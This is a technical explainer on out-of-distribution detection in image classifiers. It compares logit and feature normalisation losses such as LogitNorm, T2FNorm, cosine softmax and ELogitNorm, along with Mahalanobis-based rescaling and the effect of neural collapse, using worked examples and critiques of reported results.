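The matrix removes the part of $p-q$ that points along $z$. Gradient descent therefore turns the logit vector towards a direction with lower loss, without directly lengthening it.

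### The lowest reachable loss

With a fixed length, the loss can no longer approach zero. The lowest possible value follows from the gaps $g_j=\hat z_y-\hat z_j$ between the correct class and the others, because

$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{-g_j/\tau}\Big).$$

The exponential is convex, so for a given average gap the sum is smallest when all the gaps are equal. The average gap is the inner product of $\hat z$ with a vector that has 1 for the correct class and $-1/(C-1)$ for every other class. That vector has length $\sqrt{C/(C-1)}$, and its inner product with a unit vector cannot exceed its length. The unit vector in the same direction reaches this maximum and also makes all gaps equal, which gives the exact minimum

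$$L_{\min}=\log\left(1+(C-1)\,e^{-\sqrt{C/(C-1)}/\tau}\right).$$

Wei and colleagues give a looser bound, with $2/\tau$ in the exponent. They assume that the correct logit is $1/\tau$ and all the others are $-1/\tau$, but with ten classes that vector would be $\sqrt{10}$ times the allowed length. At $\tau=1$, their bound is 0.80, while the true minimum is 1.42.

| Temperature | Lowest loss, 10 classes | Highest probability of the correct class | Lowest loss, 100 classes | Highest probability of the correct class |
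|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.24 | 3.62 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 2.66 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 0.04 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | above 0.9999 | about 10⁻⁹ | above 0.9999 |

At $\tau=1$, a network with ten classes can never give the correct class a probability above 0.24, so its loss has a high minimum. Wei and colleagues say that this can make optimisation difficult. The reason may be that examples the network already classifies correctly still contribute much of the training signal. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and $\tau=1$, the gradient when the first class is correct is about two-thirds as large as when the third class is correct. At $\tau=0.1$ it is about 70 times smaller, so training concentrates on the mistakes.

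Wei and colleagues therefore tried only values between 0.001 and 0.05. They used images of Gaussian noise as validation data and chose 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

### Length as a detection signal

After training, the detector uses the original logits without dividing by their length, which preserves the difference in length that now exists between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Wei and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and measured the average logit length on CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images. They also tried the more obvious remedy, adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert$ to cross-entropy.

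Replacing $1/\tau$ with the length of a logit vector in the formula for the lowest loss gives the highest softmax confidence that a vector of that length can produce. The table lists this maximum for each average length. It also lists FPR95 with softmax confidence as the detection score, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Training loss | Logit length, CIFAR-10 | Logit length, SVHN | Confidence ceiling at these lengths | FPR95 (%) |
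|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | above 99.9% for both | 49.5 |
| Cross-entropy with length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 45% and 41% | 57.6 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 35% and 16% | 15.7 |

The penalty shortened CIFAR-10 and SVHN logits by about the same factor, so it did not help separate the two datasets. With LogitNorm, SVHN logits were a third as long as CIFAR-10 logits. Shortening the logits therefore does not help by itself.

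The loss has no term that would make OOD logits short, and Wei and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work. A plausible explanation is that cross-entropy lengthens the logits of training images by changing weights that all inputs share, so it also lengthens the logits of house-number images. Without this effect, length would depend more on how many learned patterns an image contains.

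LogitNorm's confidence values need rescaling before they can be used as probabilities. The LogitNorm network classified 94.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its average confidence was about 28%. Dividing all logits by one fitted constant after training brought the calibration error below that of cross-entropy.

Short logits can also make other scores less effective. *T2FNorm* reports that with the energy score, $-T\log\sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, LogitNorm raised average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 34.5% to 55.3% over three architectures. Wei and colleagues had found an improvement, from 26.8% to 19.1%, but they had lowered the score's temperature $T$ to 0.1 for the LogitNorm network. That setting probably explains much of the disagreement. When the logits are short compared with $T$, the energy score depends mostly on their average and hardly at all on how far the largest one exceeds the rest.

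### Normalising features in training only

LogitNorm scales the logit vector, which has ten or a hundred entries. T2FNorm instead scales the feature vector $h$, which has 512 entries in a ResNet-18. It passes $h/(\tau\lVert h\rVert)$ to the final layer during training and when predicting a class. To compute the detection score, it passes $h/\tau$ to the same layer, so the score still depends on the length of $h$.

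Whether a loss controls the length of the logits or of the features matters for distance-based detection. The table gives the loss with $\tau=1$ for a training point of the first class at three positions, using the weights $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ from the earlier two-class example.

| Training loss | Example at (3, 0) | Example at (6, 0) | Example at (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0025 | 0.000006 | 0.0025 |
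| LogitNorm | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| Feature normalisation | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.263 |

At $(3,4)$, only feature normalisation has a gradient in the vertical component, and in a ResNet-18 this gradient acts in all 512 feature directions. LogitNorm's gradient with respect to the features is a combination of the class weight vectors, so on CIFAR-10 it acts in at most ten independent directions, one more than cross-entropy.

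Feature normalisation also puts no fixed minimum on the loss, because the final layer can still learn longer weight vectors. This probably explains why T2FNorm, which uses a temperature of 0.1 by default, worked at any temperature from 0.05 to 1.

*T2FNorm* reports that ResNet-18 features trained with its method on CIFAR-10 had an average length of 0.90 for ID images and 0.15 for OOD images. The averages were 1.90 and 0.69 with LogitNorm, and 6.16 and 5.43 with cross-entropy. The paper concludes that ID features lie close to a sphere even before scaling, but an average length near one does not show that individual features have similar lengths.

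Most of T2FNorm's detection performance came from the difference in feature length. With softmax confidence, the network had an average FPR95 of 19.7% over nine OOD datasets. Normalising the features during scoring as well raised this to 48.7%, slightly below the 53.4% for cross-entropy. T2FNorm improved only slightly on LogitNorm. Averaged over three architectures, FPR95 with softmax confidence was 21.0% for T2FNorm and 22.9% for LogitNorm on CIFAR-10, and 65.1% and 67.6% on CIFAR-100.

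None of these experiments used a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score. The standard nearest-neighbour score scales features to length one, which removes the difference in length that T2FNorm creates. T2FNorm could therefore improve that score only by changing the directions of the features.

### Cosine softmax with length and distance

Noh, Jeong and Lee, in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, normalise both the features and the class weights during training. The logit becomes a cosine divided by a temperature:

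$$z_c=\frac{1}{T}\,\frac{w_c^\top h}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The temperature $T$ was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CIFAR-100, the values that gave the best classification accuracy. As with LogitNorm, a large temperature would give the loss a high lower bound, because neither the features nor the weights can make the logits larger.

Their detector then uses length and distance together. For each block of layers $B$ in the network it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The score is the feature length divided by the product of these distances:

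$$\text{COD}(x)=\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\prod_B S_{\text{Maha},B}(x)}.$$

A high score means a familiar input. For the last block, the distance is computed on features scaled to length one, so feature length affects the score only through the numerator, where a short vector always makes an input look less familiar. Unscaled features gave heavily overlapping distances for ID and OOD images, and normalising them reduced the overlap.

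Noh and colleagues argue mathematically that feature length should be proportional to the probability that an input is in-distribution. They write the cosine as one fraction and a ratio of probabilities as another, then match the denominators. Two fractions can be proportional even if their denominators are not, so the argument doesn't prove the claim. A simple experiment supports it better. When they blended CIFAR-10 images with SVHN images in varying proportions, the average feature length fell as the share of SVHN rose.

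With a 100-layer DenseNet, the method's average FPR95 over six OOD datasets was 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 9.0% on CIFAR-100. The full Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, which uses image perturbations and a tuned combination of layers, had 14.9% and 25.0%. But the two methods differ in their loss, their use of feature length and how they combine layers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss alone. Five of the six OOD datasets also consist of cropped or resized images, which early layers may recognise by texture rather than content.

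A further test with ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, supports that suspicion. Noh and colleagues tested each block on images rotated by 90 degrees. Distances computed at the last block separated these from upright images with an AUROC above 80%, but distances from earlier blocks gave about 50%, which is chance level. The researchers therefore used only the last block, and AUROC ranged from 80.4% for food photographs to 96.2% for pets. These results were about the same as those of CSI, a contrastive method that needs more resources to train.

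Noh and colleagues took a DenseNet trained with ordinary cross-entropy and retrained its last block and classifier for 20 epochs with the cosine loss. The resulting network detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as one trained from scratch with the cosine loss. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.4% to 75.7% on CIFAR-100, whereas training from scratch with the cosine loss had matched cross-entropy on both datasets.

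### What LogitNorm does to the features

To examine the feature space that LogitNorm produces, Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed the covariance matrix of the training features. The matrix's singular values show how much the features vary in each direction. With LogitNorm, several singular values were close to zero and a few directions held most of the variation, which the paper calls dimensional collapse. Ding and colleagues also argue that LogitNorm draws features towards the origin, where OOD features already tended to gather in the paper's two-dimensional plots.

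The effect of the lost variation on a distance score depends on whether OOD features still vary in the directions where ID features have stopped varying. If they do, the Mahalanobis score becomes more sensitive in those directions, because it divides by a small variance. If the features no longer vary there for any input, no score can recover the lost information. The singular values of the training features look the same in both cases.

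They explain the collapse by treating the length of the logits as proportional to the length of the features, which was roughly true in their networks. Under this approximation, LogitNorm divides the logits by the features' distance from the origin, and they think this encourages the features to gather around that single point.

The approximation does not hold for every feature vector, though. The 512 feature dimensions map to only ten logits, so a long feature vector can still give logits of zero. LogitNorm's divisor is therefore zero on a set of about 502 dimensions. Ding and colleagues treat this set as a single point and contrast it with the 503-dimensional set on which their own loss's divisor is zero. Under the exact formula, the two sets have almost the same dimension, so the difference in dimension cannot explain why the two losses produce different features, and the cause of the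 measured collapse is less well established than the collapse itself.

### ELogitNorm: scaling by distance to the boundaries

Their replacement, extended logit normalisation or ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the features to the decision boundaries of the predicted class. With $m$ for the predicted class,

$$D(h)=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i\neq m}\frac{\left|(w_m-w_i)^\top h+b_m-b_i\right|}{\lVert w_m-w_i\rVert},$$

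and the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{z_y/D(h)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/D(h)}}.$$

The numerator of each term in $D$ is the gap between two logits. If every pair of weight vectors is the same distance $\ell$ apart, $D$ is the average logit gap divided by $\ell$. Dividing the logits by $D$ then gives gaps that always average exactly $\ell$, wherever the features lie. For a correctly classified example, the loss depends only on how evenly that total is shared among the rival classes. It is lowest when all gaps are equal, at

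$$\log\left(1+(C-1)e^{-\ell}\right).$$

For example, with three classes and $\ell=4$, the loss is 0.036 if the predicted class's logit is 4 above each of the other two. If it is 7 above one and only 1 above the other, the average gap is still 4, but the loss rises to 0.31. The loss therefore pushes examples away from the nearest decision boundary.

In this formula, $\ell$ acts as an inverse temperature. It depends on the final layer's weights, which the network learns anyway, so ELogitNorm has no temperature to tune. Ding and colleagues call it hyperparameter-free. But weight decay also acts on those weights, so the strength of the decay probably affects how sharply the loss distinguishes the classes.

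Like cross-entropy, ELogitNorm does not directly affect the 503 spare directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, because moving features along them changes neither the logit gaps nor the boundary distances. However, the measured singular values were more uniform with ELogitNorm than with LogitNorm.

### ELogitNorm results

The table shows mean AUROC in percent under the OpenOOD protocol. Ding and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for the first three ID datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. Their nearest-neighbour comparison does not include LogitNorm.

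| ID data and score | Near-OOD: cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm | Far-OOD: cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax confidence | 88.03 | 92.33 | 92.89 | 90.73 | 96.74 | 96.68 |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbour | 90.64 | – | 92.56 | 92.96 | – | 96.60 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax confidence | 80.27 | 78.47 | 79.68 | 77.76 | 81.53 | 84.51 |
| CIFAR-100, nearest neighbour | 80.18 | – | 80.12 | 82.40 | – | 82.84 |
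| ImageNet-200, softmax confidence | 83.34 | 82.66 | 83.06 | 90.13 | 93.04 | 93.58 |
| ImageNet-200, nearest neighbour | 81.57 | – | 82.73 | 93.16 | – | 96.08 |
| ImageNet-1K, softmax confidence | 76.02 | 74.62 | 76.88 | 85.23 | 91.54 | 93.19 |

On CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm improved the nearest-neighbour score by 1.9 points for near-OOD data and 3.6 points for far-OOD data. The near-OOD gain may be slightly smaller, because the paper gives a mean of 92.56% for the two near-OOD datasets, but their individual results, 90.96% and 93.29%, average 92.1%. Softmax confidence improved more than the nearest-neighbour score and ended up level with it.

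On CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour score's performance hardly changed. Its far-OOD average rose by 0.4 points only because AUROC on MNIST went from 82.4% to 85.9%. AUROC fell slightly on SVHN, textures and Places365. On ImageNet-200, the far-OOD average rose more clearly, by 2.9 points.

The ImageNet-1K results show the same split between far- and near-OOD data. Both LogitNorm and ELogitNorm improved far-OOD detection by more than 6 points. On near-OOD data, LogitNorm lost 1.4 points and ELogitNorm gained 0.9. ELogitNorm's near-OOD gain is an average over two datasets. It raised AUROC from 80.0% to 83.2% on NINCO but lowered it from 72.1% to 70.5% on SSB-hard, a set of ImageNet classes outside the 1,000 used for training. These networks were fine-tuned for 30 epochs. The scores are softmax confidence, so the results don't directly measure distance-based detection at this scale.

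In reply to a reviewer, Ding and colleagues also tested ImageNet-200 networks in the full-spectrum setting, where the ID test images include corrupted and restyled ones. Far-OOD AUROC with softmax confidence was 66.1% for cross-entropy, 72.4% for LogitNorm and 73.6% for ELogitNorm. Near-OOD AUROC was between 52% and 54% for all three, barely above chance, so controlling logit length did little to help the detector tell new classes that resemble the training classes from familiar classes with a changed appearance.

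### Accuracy with LogitNorm and its variants

Wei and colleagues found that LogitNorm caused almost no loss of accuracy. With it, a ResNet-34 reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.0% for cross-entropy, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.1%, compared with 75.2%. In later tests reported in *T2FNorm*, LogitNorm lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points on all three architectures. The T2FNorm method stayed within about half a point of cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets.

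Ding and colleagues measured accuracy after a short and a long training schedule. The short schedule lasted 100 epochs on CIFAR and 90 on ImageNet-200. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, short | CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | CIFAR-100, short | CIFAR-100, 200 epochs | ImageNet-200, short | ImageNet-200, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.06 | 95.10 | 77.25 | 77.47 | 86.37 | 86.58 |
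| LogitNorm | 94.30 | 94.83 | 76.34 | 76.06 | 86.04 | 86.41 |
| ELogitNorm | 94.47 | 95.11 | 76.67 | 77.37 | 86.39 | 87.12 |

After 200 epochs, ELogitNorm matched cross-entropy's accuracy on both CIFAR datasets and exceeded it by half a point on ImageNet-200. But according to the paper, the detection experiments used the short schedule, after which ELogitNorm was 0.6 points less accurate than cross-entropy on each CIFAR dataset. The claim that it improves detection without reducing accuracy therefore combines detection results from one schedule with accuracy from another. The detection gain may well persist with longer training, but these figures don't show that.

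### Scaling features without retraining

A detector can also remove differences in feature length after training, without reducing accuracy. Mahalanobis++, the method of Müller and Hein, scales all features to length one, then recomputes the class means and covariance and applies the usual Mahalanobis score.

Scaling features to length one keeps an OOD input from appearing closer to a class just because its features are short. Suppose the features of one class have an average length of 10, with a standard deviation of 3 along the class direction and 0.5 perpendicular to it. An OOD input points 11.5° away from the class direction. If its features have length 10, they lie 2.0 units, or four standard deviations, off the axis, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 16. If they have length 4, they lie only 0.8 units off the axis, and the squared distance falls to about 7, even though that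 length is unusual for the class. After scaling to length one, the input is equally far from the class in both cases.

In the networks that Müller and Hein tested, scaling the feature vectors let the detector catch OOD inputs whose vectors were originally short. The scores depended much less on the original length, and the feature distribution came closer to the shared Gaussian shape that the Mahalanobis score assumes. Mahalanobis++ did better than the nearest-neighbour score and cosine similarity in every case Müller and Hein considered.

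The apparent conflict with T2FNorm, whose FPR95 more than doubled with normalisation at test time, comes from how the two methods use length. T2FNorm trains the network so that length separates ID from OOD inputs, then uses a confidence score that grows with length. An ordinary pretrained network has no such training, and its varying lengths mostly act as noise in the Mahalanobis score.

### Choosing how much to rescale

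Scaling every vector to length one is not always the best choice. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, replaced it with an adjustable version,

$$\phi_\beta(h)=\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

Dividing a feature vector $h$ by $\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}$ keeps its direction and changes its length to $\lVert h\rVert^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives them unit length, as in Mahalanobis++. Vectors of length 4 and 9 have lengths 2 and 3 after scaling with $\beta=0.5$, and 16 and 81 with $\beta=-1$. When $\beta$ is above 1, longer vectors become the shorter ones, so with $\beta=2$ the lengths are 0.25 and 0.11.

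The best value of $\beta$ differed widely between networks and between OOD datasets. Since an engineer has no OOD data to tune it on, Janiak and colleagues choose it from two measurements of the ID features:

1. Local intrinsic dimensionality, $m$, estimates how many directions the features spread in around a typical example. With $r_j$ for the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour and $k=50$, the estimate for one example is $-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$. It is high when all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance, as happens in spaces of many dimensions.
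2. The spectral slope, $s$, describes how quickly the variation within classes falls from one direction to the next. They sort the eigenvalues of the within-class covariance from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms. A steep slope means that a few directions hold most of the variation.

Across networks, a lower product $m|s|$ went with better Mahalanobis detection. To choose $\beta$ for one network, Janiak and colleagues compute the product at values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2 and look for the most pronounced turning point inside that range. This is usually a peak, even though low values of the product were better in the comparison across networks. They acknowledge that a pattern across networks need not identify the best setting within one. The reasoning behind the rule is loose, so it is best judged by its results.

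The tests covered 12 transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five OOD datasets, for all 12 models together and for three of them individually. Labels in brackets show the larger image sets used for pretraining or fine-tuning before ImageNet-1K.

| Mahalanobis features | Mean of 12 networks | ViT-L (ImageNet-21K) | CLIP (ImageNet-12K) | EVA02 (ImageNet-21K) |
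|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 37.2 | 25.3 | 33.5 | 40.8 |
| Length one | 36.0 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 38.2 |
| Chosen β | 35.3 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 39.5 |

Scaling to length one helped on ten of the 12 networks. On the other two, both vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, it raised FPR95 by about 3 points, so the improvement that Müller and Hein found across 44 models does not extend to every network. The chosen $\beta$ avoided nearly all of that increase. It beat both fixed settings on seven networks, but its average was only 0.2 points better than picking the better fixed setting for each network, so it is useful mainly for avoiding normalisation where it hurts.

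Janiak and colleagues also measured how much the logarithm of the Mahalanobis score varies among ID inputs. In the networks they plotted, as $\beta$ increased, this variation grew for a vision transformer and shrank for CLIP and BEiTv2. That fits the results in the table, since the detection threshold must be high enough to accept ID inputs with unusually large scores.

The choice of network affected FPR95 far more than the scaling did. With the chosen $\beta$, FPR95 ranged from 25.3% for the best of the 12 networks to 45.5% for the worst. The gains from retraining and from rescaling are not directly comparable, because LogitNorm and its variants were tested on small ResNets rather than these networks, and neither Wei and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues tried the Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour score already scales features to length one, so ELogitNorm's improvement with this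 score on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 must come from better feature directions, which rescaling lengths cannot change. On CIFAR-100, retraining gave almost no improvement.

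## How tightly classes should collapse

Rescaling feature lengths doesn't settle how much variation each class should keep. One view is that training should push the features towards neural collapse, where each class shrinks to a point, because tight classes leave more room for OOD inputs to fall outside them. Another is that training should limit collapse, because it discards variation that a detector could use to recognise OOD inputs.

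The effect of narrower classes on a distance score depends on whether OOD features narrow too, as with the variation lost under LogitNorm. In the earlier example with class centres at $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, suppose class A has a vertical standard deviation of 4 and an OOD input has features $(3,8)$. Training could pull the training examples towards their centre and leave the OOD input where it is. Or it could make the network less sensitive to whatever the vertical coordinate measures, which would shrink that coordinate for every input.

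| Quantity | Before | Only the class narrows | The coordinate shrinks for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical standard deviation of the class | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Euclidean distance of the OOD input from the centre | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 4 | 400 | 4 |
| The same, with 1 added to each variance | 3.8 | 55 | 0.55 |

Narrowing only the class's spread multiplies the squared Mahalanobis distance by 100. Shrinking the coordinate for all inputs leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the offset and the spread shrink together, but it reduces the Euclidean distance to a tenth. Adding a common safeguard against dividing by variances close to zero, as in the last row, makes the Mahalanobis distance fall too.

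### Spreading the encoder and tightening a later layer

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) report evidence for the first view. They measured collapse at successive layers of a VGG17, an older convolutional network, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Across layers, stronger collapse correlated with better OOD detection (0.77), and weaker collapse correlated with better features for learning new classes (0.60). But later layers differ from earlier ones in much more than collapse, so these correlations do not show that collapse caused either effect.

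Because a single layer seemed unable to serve both purposes, Harun and colleagues split the network in two. The encoder, the ordinary feature extractor, keeps its classes spread out. A small projector after it tightens them, and the classifier takes the projector's output as input.

To spread the encoder features, they reward entropy, which measures how widely a probability density spreads. As every class shrinks towards a point, the entropy of the whole feature distribution falls without limit. Harun and colleagues estimate it from the distance between each example and its nearest neighbour in the batch. With $u_n$ for the encoder features scaled to length one, the added loss is

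$$L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{i\neq n}\lVert u_n-u_i\rVert\Big),$$

and the total loss is cross-entropy plus 0.05 times this term. An example whose nearest neighbour is 0.1 away contributes 2.3 to the sum, and one whose neighbour is 0.01 away contributes 4.6. After weighting, these are only 0.12 and 0.23, but the push that separates the two examples is ten times stronger at the shorter distance. A batch of 512 images contains about five of each class, so in a well-clustered layer the nearest neighbour usually belongs to the same class.

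The projector has two layers, which in the VGG17 expand the 512 features to 2,048 and reduce them to 512 again. Harun and colleagues set its weights to a simplex frame, never train them, and scale the output to unit length. They chose this frame because class means approach a simplex frame under neural collapse. However, the projector's frame has one vector per layer output rather than one per class, so it does not itself assign a position to any class, and whether it tightens the classes has to be measured.

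Their measure of collapse is

$$\text{NC1}=\frac1C\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means. Lower values mean stronger collapse. The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction in which the class means do not differ. In the two-class example, with a horizontal standard deviation of 1, NC1 is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac19\approx0.056$ whatever the vertical spread. With 100 classes and 512 features, it ignores at least 413 directions, which are the ones that cross-entropy leaves free and that a Mahalanobis score can use.

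### Results on ImageNet-100

Harun and colleagues tested three networks on eight OOD sets: NINCO, ImageNet-R, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and collections of flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. The last column gives the transfer error, which is the share of OOD images that a new classifier puts in the wrong class after being trained on the frozen encoder features to recognize the OOD sets' own classes. All figures except NC1 are percentages.

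| Network | Training | ID error | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Baseline | 12.18 | 0.766 | 94.92 | 49.54 |
| VGG17 | Full method | 12.62 | 0.393 | 65.10 | 41.85 |
| ResNet-18 | Baseline | 15.38 | 1.11 | 97.40 | 49.42 |
| ResNet-18 | Full method | 16.14 | 0.341 | 69.70 | 47.72 |
| ViT-Tiny | Baseline | 31.78 | 2.467 | 90.17 | 52.68 |
| ViT-Tiny | Full method | 32.04 | 2.748 | 83.16 | 52.63 |

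FPR95 fell by almost 30 points for the VGG17 and 28 for the ResNet-18, while ID error rose by less than a point. But the baselines were very weak. A detector that accepted 95% of images at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, about the same as the baseline VGG17 and better than the baseline ResNet-18. Even with the full method, the VGG17 accepted nearly two-thirds of OOD images on average and 99% of the aircraft. Some ImageNet-R images may also show classes the network was trained on, because the dataset consists of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

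The detection score was energy, which is computed from the logits, so these results don't show how the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score would respond to the same training. Using energy may also explain the weak baselines. Ordinary training does not fully control this score, because adding 5 to every logit changes the energy by 5 but leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged.

The FPR95 of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, improved by 7 points even though its NC1 rose, meaning that the features the detector used had become less collapsed. Variants of the VGG17 method, for which NC1 was measured on the projector's output, also show no connection between collapse and detection.

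| VGG17 variant | NC1 | FPR95 (%) | ID error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy term | 0.260 | 67.46 | 13.46 |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.73 | 13.48 |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37 | 12.86 |
| Full method | 0.393 | 65.10 | 12.62 |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00 | 15.10 |
| No scaling to length one | 0.579 | 68.93 | 12.74 |

As Harun and colleagues emphasise, freezing the projector and scaling its output both strengthened collapse and improved detection. But the three most collapsed variants were worse at detection than the full method, and the rank correlation between the first two columns is only 0.09. The frozen two-layer projector clearly helped with the energy score, but NC1 does not explain why.

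The effects of the entropy term further complicate the first view. The term spread out the encoder features, raising their NC1 from 1.31 to 2.18, and also loosened the projector's clusters. Detection from the projector still improved by 2.4 points, and ID error fell by 0.8.

### The cost for new tasks

Making classes collapse more tightly in the later layer made its features less useful for new classes. The table compares the two parts of each network trained with the full method. All values are percentages.

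| Network | Transfer error, encoder | Transfer error, projector | FPR95, encoder | FPR95, projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 41.85 | 66.36 | 87.62 | 65.10 |
| ResNet-18 | 47.72 | 63.08 | 86.17 | 69.70 |
| ViT-Tiny | 52.63 | 63.53 | 90.89 | 83.16 |

In all three networks, the projector's features were better than the encoder's for detecting out-of-distribution inputs but transferred less well to new tasks. An engineer can keep both parts and use the encoder for new tasks, so the weaker transfer matters only to someone who reuses the projector's features.

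Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch, with group normalisation, which uses each image's own statistics. The full method needed this change to achieve lower transfer error than the VGG17 baseline. With batch normalisation and the rest of the method unchanged, transfer error was 51.96%, higher than the baseline's 49.54%. FPR95 was 69.47%, so most of the detection gain did not need the replacement.

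Other losses that tighten classes have a similar cost. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between examples of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, the separation is 0.6. They then froze each network and trained new classifiers on its features. The table shows five of the losses, including the same normalisation of logits that LogitNorm uses.

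| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Car models, linear classifier (%) | CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 67.4 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 66.3 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 63.1 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 61.5 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 44.3 |

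Every alternative loss increased class separation, and all but squared error gave a statistically significant gain in ImageNet accuracy. None produced features that transferred better to new tasks overall. Across the nine losses, greater class separation tended to go with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93).

An experiment with the cosine softmax isolates the effect better, because only the temperature $\tau$ changes. When $\tau$ is high, the loss stays large until the classes are far apart. With 1,000 classes and a gap of 0.2 between the correct cosine and each other cosine, the loss is about 0.000002 at $\tau=0.01$ but 4.4 at $\tau=0.08$. Raising $\tau$ from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77 and left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%. Accuracy on car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%, because the extra tightening discarded much of the information that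 distinguishes one car from another.

Kornblith and colleagues describe such features as overfitted to the training classes rather than the training images. Consistent with this, slightly greater separation helped on only one of their eight transfer datasets, pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds correspond to ImageNet classes. The damage is confined to the last third of the network. Retraining all the layers on the new task removed most of the difference between the nine losses, leaving their average accuracies between 85.1% and 86.4%.

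Features that transfer poorly can still work well for detection. If a network maps every kind of flower to one point far from all the training classes, a distance score detects every flower, but no classifier can use those features to tell a rose from a tulip. If it maps them all onto a training class instead, both tasks fail. Kornblith and colleagues did not test detection, so their results show that tightening removes information about new classes, but not whether losing it harms detection.

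### Collapse when all the training images look alike

The strongest argument for the second view comes from classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as a network that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into six types. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call such data single-domain. They argue that training on it makes the network insensitive to the features that would reveal an image from outside that domain, an effect they call domain-sensitivity collapse.

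A linear model shows how training can remove information that a detector needs. Let an input be $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes features $Ax$ and classifies them linearly, with a penalty on the size of all its weights. Weights in $A$ that respond to directions orthogonal to $a$ add to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best $A$ ignores those directions. If $a=(1,0)$, then $A$ ignores the second coordinate of every input, not just of the training data. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,10)$ therefore get identical features, and no score computed from those features can distinguish them.

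Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. They measured how many directions the features used with the effective rank,

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance in direction $i$. Variance spread evenly over five directions gives an effective rank of 5. Although a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, the effective rank on six of the datasets was close to the number of training classes. For colon tissue it was 5.2 with six classes. Rocks and waste were the exceptions, with effective ranks of 308 and 79 for five and six classes, because images within those classes vary much more. Harun and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a VGG17 on ten ImageNet classes, where the effective rank of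 the encoder features fell to about the number of classes unless they added the entropy term.

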